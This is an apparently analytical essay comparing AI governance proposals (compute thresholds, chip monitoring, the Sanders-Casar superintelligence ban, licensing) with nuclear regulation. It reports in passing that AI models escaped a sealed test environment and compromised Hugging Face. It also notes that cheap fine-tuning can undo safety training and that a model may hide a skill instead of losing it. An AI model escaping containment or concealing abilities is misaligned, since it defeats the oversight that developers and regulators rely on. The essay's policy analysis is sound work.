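| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

For a training run in the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors all of its training code and data, and use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much compute as the draft's upper limit, so developers could not repeat work they had already published. The draft lets its technical body exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

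Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into training it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends compute thresholds on similar grounds. It argues that testing a model for dangerous abilities finds only the dangers the testers thought of, whereas anybody can agree on a count of operations.

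Inspectors would then have to check what happens inside the declared data centres. They could use cameras and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they had run, and inspectors would rerun some of it to see whether the results matched. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites outside the register, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But these need the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, whose use the draft also encourages.

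The last step has no close nuclear equivalent, because a chip can be built to restrict or report its own use. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would stop at a compute limit or need a licence to run, but concede that such hardware is not ready. Belfield mentions a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that responds late may be in use for an unreported training run. A cruder method is to connect chips with slow cables, which would prevent training but still allow finished models to run, because training requires much more traffic between chips.

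Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check. Armies and intelligence agencies will dislike having foreign inspectors in their data centres, so the draft allows lighter access for sensitive sites. Under a similar exception in nuclear safeguards, a state may withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine if it promises not to use the material in a bomb.

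Counting chips reveals less than counting plutonium. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but chips used for a forbidden training run are still in their racks afterward. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. The IAEA has the same difficulty at enrichment plants, where it must check for secret production as well as missing stock, but centrifuges at least leave some uranium behind that inspectors can measure.

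There is also less time for detection. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips use a fast low-precision format and run at half their theoretical speed.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
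| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Monthly inspections would be useless against the largest clusters, so the draft would station inspectors there permanently. The schedule is sensible in that authorities would find most clusters at about the time those clusters could finish a forbidden training run. However, it contradicts the draft's requirement to register every cluster above 16 chips within 120 days. The two-year figure is probably more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

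### A threshold that ages

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be no more useful to a bomb-maker in ten years than it is today, but a fixed amount of compute becomes more useful to an AI developer as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less of it. If training a model to reach some ability takes T operations now, and that number falls by a factor of k each year, it will take T/kᵗ operations after t years. A limit on training compute that is meant to keep the ability out of reach must therefore fall from T to T/kᵗ over the same period.

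Scher and colleagues set k at 3, based on a March 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. The number of chips that inspectors can safely ignore has to fall at the same rate, because a smaller training run needs fewer chips to finish in the same time. The limits would have to change as follows, starting from the draft's figures.

| Years after the limits are set | Training limit, in FLOP | Largest cluster left unmonitored, in H100-equivalents |
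|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |

If 10²⁴ FLOP was the right limit when the draft appeared in November 2025, the right limit in December 2026 is about a third of that. After two and a half years, governments would have to track individual H100s, and then ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

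The result depends a good deal on k. If k is 3, the limit falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. If k is 2, the same fall takes between six and seven years, and if k is 10, it takes two. The estimate of k is more than two years old, and the true rate may have changed. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems able to do AI research could raise the rate.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites much larger annual declines, of 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task, but these are in the price of running a finished model. Cheaper hardware can lower that price even if training needs as many operations as before, so these numbers should not go into the formula.

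Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Another such invention would shorten a threshold's useful life by nearly two years, with little warning. A limit on training compute also misses gains that come after training, such as those from letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers.

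One remedy is to keep revising the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

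Belfield instead expects thresholds to rise. He describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for extra scrutiny, intended to increase over time so that it covers only a few of the largest models. That suits a regulator who wants to examine the newest models, and it spares small developers the paperwork. But it would not keep a particular ability out of reach, since developers could get the same ability with less compute every year and stay further below the threshold. A politician who wants to ban an ability needs a limit that falls, which would cover more laboratories and universities every year.

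The other remedy is to slow the research that makes k so large. The draft would prohibit work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI and on better AI chips, while allowing research on specific uses such as drug discovery. If the ban cut k to 1.2, the limit would take about 25 years instead of four to fall a hundredfold. How long the scheme lasts therefore depends more on the research ban than on the register of chips.

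That complicates the nuclear comparison, because inspectors can't seal ideas as they can seal equipment. One precedent for controlling ideas is the American law that makes information about bomb design secret from the moment someone thinks of it, though no court has settled whether the law is constitutional. Scher and colleagues hope to interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. But they concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice, and those people are the most likely to produce a sudden jump in capability.

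### New chips, old chips and scattered chips

The case for chip controls is strongest for chips not yet made, because few companies are involved in producing them. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers restrict, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

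Inspectors at a few factories could therefore track almost every new chip to a registered data centre. The main exception is China's growing chip industry, and a state that wanted to escape the controls would have a strong reason to build its own. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites, and Scher and colleagues hope it would accept a similar arrangement for chips.

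Chips that companies have already sold are harder to control. Some plans register only new chips, on the reasoning that these will soon greatly outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At the 2025 price of an H100, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough to reach the draft's prohibited limit in two to three days.

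Smuggled chips still need a building and electricity, which can help inspectors find them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses as much power as a small city, and Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of about 10,000 from their size, heat and power lines. They also propose inspecting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre. To find smaller clusters, the authorities would depend on sales records, informers and undercover purchases.

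Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, unlike plutonium, so a hidden stock would lose value if its owner could not replace it. But with k at 3, three years of research would cut the number of chips needed for a given ability by a factor of 27. A hidden stock could lose nine-tenths of its chips in that time and still be more dangerous than at the start. Waiting for chips to fail will therefore not solve the problem unless someone slows the research.

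Someone could also avoid the register by dividing the chips among many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would all stay under the registration limit. Together, their 1,600 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked as efficiently as chips in one building. In practice they would take longer, because training needs fast connections and ordinary internet links are slow.

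To prevent this, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on a task together, wherever they are, and bans research on methods for training across scattered sites. The cluster rule defines what is illegal but doesn't help inspectors find it. The research ban implies that slow connections are only a temporary protection, and Belfield likewise says that advances in scattered training would make his own proposals much less attractive.

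Governments could avoid many of these problems by destroying AI chips and stopping production. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that then decided to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because the world would also lose the use of existing AI, and because they think monitoring can work.

### Abilities that need little new training

A developer may be able to avoid a large training run through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, including one built by somebody else. The new model may need much less compute than the stronger one did, and a threshold that counts only the new model's training leaves out the compute used to train the stronger one.

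Under the draft, inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP and might recognise another model's answers in it, but nobody would inspect smaller runs. Gomes suggests protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, inside secure chips, and marking its outputs so that investigators can trace them. Neither measure would stop a customer from collecting many ordinary answers. However, a distilled model mostly gains abilities that its teacher already has, so a ban on training more powerful teachers would limit how capable distilled models could become, if it came early enough.

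Downloadable models are a bigger problem, because users don't have to train them. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. People can run compressed versions of some of them on home computers, outside any data centre an inspector might visit.

Gomes cites experiments in which fine-tuning a commercial model on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid its safety training. The draft's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, was not meant to cover fine-tuning this small. The model's weights were secret, but the experimenters used a service that let customers fine-tune it, so keeping weights private does not solve the problem by itself.

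Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot recall weights people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these were public. The draft would let people keep using them and only prevent anyone from improving them substantially with a large amount of extra training.

Gomes goes further and argues that restricting open models can make the world less safe. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the right kind of chip, so many others depend on free downloads for AI they can run themselves. If richer countries cut off these downloads, he expects users to turn to smuggled chips and unregulated providers, where nobody can monitor them.

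He would rather build the checks into chips, so that they could produce proof of what they had run, and have an international body like the IAEA oversee them. This would allow wide access to models, but it has the same weakness as the registry, because the chips people already own can't produce that proof. His argument is stronger against a ban on sharing today's models, which the draft does not propose, than against a ban on training much more powerful ones.

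Scher and colleagues say that if merely running a model is dangerous, inspectors will have to monitor what people use AI for as well as what they train, which is more intrusive and may not be possible. In August 2025 they judged it not obvious that running existing models would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Developers have since released considerably stronger models. If that judgment no longer holds, the draft would need controls on AI use that Scher and colleagues have not yet worked out.

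## Licensing and banning AI systems within one country

Any government can license or ban AI on its own territory by passing a law, whereas controlling chips across borders takes a treaty. The United States first reserved nuclear technology for the government and later licensed companies to use it.

### State monopoly, then licensed reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb factories and owned all the country's fissile material. Companies could work on nuclear energy only as the commission's contractors, and much of what they learned was secret.

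By 1954 Congress wanted a nuclear power industry, and that year's Atomic Energy Act let companies build and own reactors if the commission licensed them. Congress required each plant to give "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and left the commission to define that standard. The commission also had to promote nuclear power, and critics doubted that it could do both jobs honestly. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

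A company that wants a nuclear reactor traditionally applies twice, first for a construction permit and then for an operating licence. For the permit, it submits a preliminary safety analysis, which the regulator's engineers and an independent committee of experts review, and a licensing board holds a public hearing. Once the plant is built, the company needs the operating licence, based on a final safety analysis, before it can load fuel. It then tests the reactor at low power and raises the output in stages. The regulator's inspectors have offices at the plant for as long as it runs.

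Approval in steps lets engineers finish a design while they build, but it can make the later steps harder for the regulator to refuse. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission allowed construction of an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its expert advisers had doubts about the design. Labour unions sued, arguing that the commission had to settle the safety questions before construction. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1961, but Justice William Douglas warned in dissent that momentum would favour a company that had already spent millions. Part of the reactor's fuel melted five years later, though nobody was hurt. An AI developer that had spent a billion dollars on training would put a regulator under similar pressure to approve the system.

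The company can also lose its investment. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but local authorities refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and it closed without ever selling power commercially. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a single combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction.

Operators also pay for accidents, up to a limit. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires each site to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute, up to a total of around $16 billion, so operators have a financial interest in one another's safety. Opponents of nuclear power call this cap on their liability a subsidy.

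Knowingly taking part in developing or possessing an atomic weapon without the government's authority is a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The government itself can still make these weapons.

### What Sanders and Casar would ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled its text on 23 September. It is now S. 5493 in the Senate.

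The wording of the ban seems to have narrowed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September, defined a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The later text, as Stan describes it in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and those able to destroy or disempower humanity.

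The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan, means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause by declining to fund the department, and a president could do so by leaving its posts empty.

After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Licensing a nuclear reactor involves similar steps.

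| Stage | Nuclear technology | AI under the Sanders and Casar proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | Construction permit | Charter for the company, and a plan for the system |
| Before public use | Operating licence | Final approval from the department |
| During use | Inspectors based at the plant | Monitoring for dangerous capabilities |
| At the end | Supervised dismantling, which the operator must save for | Supervised removal of dangerous capabilities, or destruction of a superintelligence |
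| Forbidden work | At least 25 years in prison for building a bomb | Up to 20 years in prison, and dissolution of the company |

Supervised removal is the least technically developed of these steps. The sponsors' examples of abilities the agency would remove are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Engineers can dilute bomb-grade uranium until it is fit only for reactor fuel, and an inspector can measure the result to confirm it. Nobody has an equally reliable way to confirm that a model has lost a skill, since training may have taught it only to stop displaying that skill. Removing a model's ability to find weaknesses in software would also make it less useful to the people who repair them. To destroy a superintelligence, officials would have to find every copy of its file.

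The 20-year maximum, which the sponsors liken to nuclear penalties, matches the maximum for the federal offence of helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, though it is lower than the minimum for building a bomb. However, the AI bill requires less knowledge on the defendant's part. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People do not build atomic bombs by accident, so requiring knowledge protects few bomb-makers, but an AI developer might well produce a forbidden ability without meaning to. The sponsors therefore have some grounds for punishing recklessness. But engineers who fear prison may also stop looking for forbidden abilities, or stop writing down what they find. Supervised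 removal would work better if companies could report a dangerous ability promptly without confessing to a crime.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action to dissolve a company and permanently end its business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a licence, but the utility can still sell electricity from its other plants.

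Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presents the bill as a way to hold developers to their own promises. OpenAI and Meta said last year that they would stop developing systems they could not operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorse the bill, but says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors to Roll Call but wanted "a more measured approach".

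### Whether models already on sale are superintelligent

On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. People usually take that term to mean AI that equals human reasoning. Such a system would presumably count as matching human reasoning under the wording of 3 September, so a prosecutor could have used Brockman's statement in court.

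Brockman's remark would not settle the case, because a court would first have to decide which humans to compare the model with. Suppose a regulator tested a model on 100 cognitive tasks, such as translating a contract, diagnosing a rash or planning a delivery route. The results might look like this, using invented scores.

| Whose performance the model must match | Tasks on which it does | "A broad range" of tasks? | "Most" tasks? |
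|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| A professional in that field | 55 | Probably | Yes |
| The best specialist alive | 15 | Arguable | No |

The same model is legal in some rows and illegal in others, and small changes in wording also matter. If ten of the 55 results against professionals were ties, only 45 would count under a law that used the word "exceed", and the model would no longer beat professionals at most tasks. If models were compared with a typical adult, many of those on sale in 2026 would probably become illegal, since few people can write working software, summarise a medical paper and translate Portuguese.

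The regulator would also have to choose the 100 tasks, and could favour the model by including more exam questions or favour people by including more months-long projects. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the 3 September version naive about the difficulty of such testing and fears that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, does support an AI agency and possibly a long pause, though.

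Another difficulty is deciding what to test. A model that fails a task alone may succeed with a search engine, a code editor and fifty copies of itself. The 3 September definition includes systems that somebody can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, which seems to cover such additions. If so, a developer would be responsible for improvements made by others, including some it perhaps had not thought of.

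Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* relays the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's answer to these objections. He argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose limits need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Nuclear law supports his first point, since regulators have worked with the

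term "adequate protection" for seventy years, though it is no clearer than "human cognitive performance".

But the nuclear regulator applies its vague standard to licences, where the worst an applicant faces is refusal. American courts are less tolerant of vagueness when the penalty is prison. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because nobody could reliably tell which crimes it covered. Since a 2024 ruling, judges also no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore be wise to give the department express power to define superintelligence by rule, and to make criminal charges depend on that rule. It did something similar in 1954, when it named plutonium and enriched uranium as controlled materials and let the commission add others.

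Senator Josh Hawley's rival bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to a summary by CongressDocket, its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, so it would exclude a highly capable system that only answers questions. The bill sets the threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁶ operations, ten times Sanders and Casar's threshold, and lets the energy secretary propose a different definition for Congress to approve.

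Reason reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. This list may matter more than the word "superintelligence", because a court could apply any of the six without comparing the system with people in general.

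The sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research, so by their own account the list already covers models on sale. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. Reason says people could dispute whether a doubling is a "great" acceleration, but notes that this question doesn't arise for a system that automates the research. If a court agreed that the list covers current models, the bill would outlaw many of the most advanced ones, though its sponsors present it mainly as a ban on something that does not yet exist. Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems. This is true because many models have none of the six traits, but the best models may have at least one.

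Casar later suggested a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November and quoted by Reason, he called it an important priority for the next Congress and said it might attract Republicans. The current bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so most of the drafting for a narrower bill remains to be done. The definition would presumably need to exclude minor uses of AI to improve AI, so that a programmer who uses it to fix one line of training code does not face prison.

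Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would allow tools with a narrow purpose, and systems well below the frontier in software, hacking and autonomy, to continue. Developers could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority "with high assurance" that they could control them. Reactor licensing similarly puts the burden on the applicant to prove that the plant is safe. Aguirre's approach also gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, whereas a permanent ban would stay in force whatever they discovered, unless Congress repealed it. The authority would still have to measure intelligence, but an error would delay a product rather than lead to a conviction.

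### Approval before release

Khanna's proposed agency would certify AI systems, and he cites aeroplanes as often as nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, then the factory's ability to follow it, then each finished aircraft. Copies of an AI model are identical, so an AI agency could skip the third step.

The Federal Aviation Administration relies on aircraft manufacturers' own employees to do much of its checking, because they know the aircraft best. Boeing staff did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would have even more trouble hiring independent experts, because the companies it regulates pay some of the highest salaries in the world.

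Engadget reported in October 2026 that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants companies to treat the release of AI models as the nuclear industry treats power plants. Developers could easily copy the way operators start a reactor in stages. They could give a new model to a small group of testers, then to selected customers and then to everyone, stopping at each stage until a regulator had seen the results. No one would have to define superintelligence, and regulators could learn from the model's real behaviour, which preliminary documents are unlikely to predict.

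However, approval at release would come too late for some dangers, because an AI system, unlike a reactor that has not yet been fueled, can do damage while its developer is still testing it. MeriTalk describes how OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. The Sanders and Casar bill covers internal use and requires plans before development, and Khanna's would require approval for self-improving systems, so both would apply earlier than a rule on releases alone. A regulator could also set rules for test environments now, and a properly sealed one costs little compared with the training it protects.

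### What licensing did to the cost of reactors

Opponents of AI licensing often cite the history of nuclear power. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s, but they eventually cancelled every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for decades afterward. If the nuclear regulator made reactors too expensive to compete, an AI regulator might do the same to AI.

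The physicist Bernard Cohen argued against the regulator in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He estimated that constantly changing rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after inflation. Builders had to tear out finished pipes and cables to meet requirements that did not exist when they started, and they paid interest on their loans in the meantime. Cohen was a strong supporter of nuclear power, but his description of the rebuilding is accurate, particularly for plants under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

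Later studies show that regulation is only part of the explanation. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared seven countries and found that costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much less in several others, and fell in South Korea. South Korea licenses its reactors too, but it repeatedly built the same few designs. The study's figures leave out interest, which makes slow American projects look cheaper than they were. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Joule*, attributed more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 to things other than the plant's hardware, such as engineering work and site supervision. Workers on recent projects got far less done per hour than the industry had expected, partly because of paperwork for the regulator and partly because of bad management.

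The timing does not fit a purely regulatory explanation either. Reactor orders collapsed after 1973, five years before Three Mile Island, when the oil crisis slowed growth in electricity demand and high interest rates made large projects expensive. A quicker licence would also have done little to help two recent projects. Two reactors in Georgia finally started up in 2023 and 2024 at a cost of about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, although the regulator had approved a standard design and granted a combined licence before the main construction began. In 2023 customers of NuScale, a company with a newly certified small reactor, abandoned their first project because its expected cost had risen too much.

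The US government has been testing the regulatory explanation since 2024. The ADVANCE Act of that year cut fees for companies developing new reactor types and directed the commission to license efficiently. Executive orders in May 2025 set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and reduced the commission's independence. That December, the commission finished its safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. Reviews can evidently go faster, but it won't be clear whether the reactors will also be cheaper until companies have built several, probably in the 2030s.

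Even an 18-month review would be very long for AI. A utility can build the same reactor design for decades, but a frontier model may be out of date before the review ends. A department that examined every model as the nuclear regulator examines a reactor would come close to imposing a permanent pause. It could avoid this by examining the developer thoroughly and each new model briefly, which the proposed charters might allow. It would also need to keep the rules unchanged while a company was training a model, which is probably the most useful lesson of the 1970s.

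Supporters of licensing reply that the spending made reactors safer. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the plant had the thick containment building that American regulators required, and very little radiation got out. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no such building and no strong independent regulator, and state ownership did not make up for the lack of one. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. If he is right, a rule that doubles the cost of a model may be worth the expense.

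Licensing does not deserve all the credit, since American operators also began inspecting one another after 1979 and have to share the cost of an accident. Licensing can also lead to deaths, because utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal, and coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident. Slower approval of AI could do similar harm if it delayed a useful medicine, and the people it would have helped would never know.

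### Who could afford a licence

Applying for a licence costs about the same for small companies as for large ones, which favours large companies. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its reactor design for certification, and a new company that can't raise that much can't compete. This worry is common in Congress. A bill on extreme AI risks from the previous U.S. Congress included a clause that new requirements should "not bar new entrants".

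Compute thresholds are meant to exempt small developers, but a well-funded start-up or a university consortium could reach the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, which is 10²⁵ operations. With 1,000 H100 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, this would take nearly eight months if the chips ran at half their theoretical speed in the usual 16-bit format, or about four months in a faster low-precision format. Reaching Hawley's threshold of 10²⁶ in the same time would require ten times as many chips, so it would apply mostly to large companies. A regulator could also help small developers by charging fees in proportion to the applicant's revenue, or by publishing standard safety tests so that newcomers did not have to invent their own.

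Some critics suspect that this advantage is why the heads of leading AI companies ask for regulation. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all called for more government oversight, and any of their companies could pay for a compliance department. But this bill would do little to favor them, because its list of forbidden traits would affect the most capable models first, while a small developer with a weaker model might have nothing to remove. The bill would be more likely to protect incumbents if Congress later dropped the ban and kept the charters.

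## International limits and the fear of falling behind

American law cannot stop laboratories in China from developing AI. Opponents of a pause argue that if one country stops alone, its rivals will take the lead and build the dangerous systems anyway. Trump makes this argument about China, and Amodei makes it more reluctantly. Reich answers that China may as well try the technology first. That is reasonable if the harm stays in China, as it might with lost jobs, but the harm from a system that escaped human control would not stay there.

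### The race as a two-player game

Suppose two countries with equally good AI each choose once whether to pause or build. If both pause, each scores 0 points. If only one builds, it gains 6 points in wealth and military power, and the other loses 10, assuming governments fear defeat more than they enjoy victory. If both build, neither gets ahead, and each gains 2 points from useful products.

Building also brings some chance of a catastrophe that costs both countries 100 points. Suppose the chance is r per cent if both build, and half that if only one does, because there is less haste and there are fewer laboratories. On average, each country then scores:

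- 0 if both pause
- 6 − r/2 if it builds alone
- −10 − r/2 if it pauses alone
- 2 − r if both build

The points are invented, but they show how much depends on r.

| Choices | Scores if r is 8 (first country, second country) | Scores if r is 16 (first country, second country) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First builds, second pauses | 2, −14 | −2, −18 |
| First pauses, second builds | −14, 2 | −18, −2 |
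| Both build | −6, −6 | −14, −14 |

At 8%, each country does better by building, whether its rival pauses (2 rather than 0) or builds (−6 rather than −14). So both build and end up with −6, although both would have had 0 if they had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 16%, a country still builds if its rival builds, but it would rather pause if its rival pauses, because even winning the race is worse than not having one. This is an assurance game, in which both sides want to stop but each needs to be sure the other will stop too.

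| Chance of catastrophe if both build | What each country prefers |
|---|---|
| Under 2% | To build, and both are glad to |
| 2% to 12% | To build, though a joint pause would be better for both (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 12% to 24% | To do whatever the other does, and best of all to pause together (assurance game) |
| Over 24% | To pause, even alone |

In the prisoner's dilemma at 8%, a country gains 2 points by cheating on a joint pause, so a treaty needs penalties. If inspectors catch half the cheats, the penalty must be more than 4 points. At 16%, no country gains by cheating, and a country will keep the treaty without any penalty if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to keep it, which inspections alone could persuade it of.

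Much of the argument about China concerns the other numbers, including the loss from falling behind. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If they are right, falling behind does less harm than it seems. If the loss is 4 points instead of 10, a country should pause alone at any danger above 12%.

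The assumption that one builder is half as dangerous as two also matters. Some people think a single superintelligence would be as deadly as a race between several. If they are right, a country never gains by pausing alone, because it faces the same risk and also loses the race. But the assurance game now applies from 6% upward, with no upper limit. The people who most fear superintelligence therefore have the strongest reason to want a joint halt, even though they have the least reason to want one country to halt alone.

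Two officials who agree on the probability of catastrophe could still disagree about which game they are playing if they score the catastrophe differently. If human extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 points instead of 100, every threshold in the second table falls to a tenth of its value, and a 3% chance is enough to justify pausing alone.

Two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington puts it at 8% and Beijing at 16%, Beijing would gladly join a pause but expects Washington to cheat, so both build. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to restrain development from the ability to measure its risk. In this game, measuring risk affects restraint, because evidence that raised Washington's estimate to 16% would make an agreement much easier to keep.

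josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, writes for friends who support a slowdown for more ordinary reasons, such as losing jobs to AI, and warns them that a unilateral one will not work. The warning is less convincing for job losses than for catastrophe. An American pause on using AI would spare American clerks whatever China did, although exporters might lose business to foreign firms that used it. But Washington would also have little to offer Beijing in a negotiation, because China does not suffer when Americans lose their jobs.

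### The plan that failed and the treaty that lasted

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed a plan to prevent an arms race. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, told the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onward. The authority would punish violators, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

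The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with the United States destroying its bombs before governments discussed inspection, and it refused to give up the veto. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and probably would not have accepted any version of the plan. American tests of two bombs in the Pacific during the talks did not help the negotiations.

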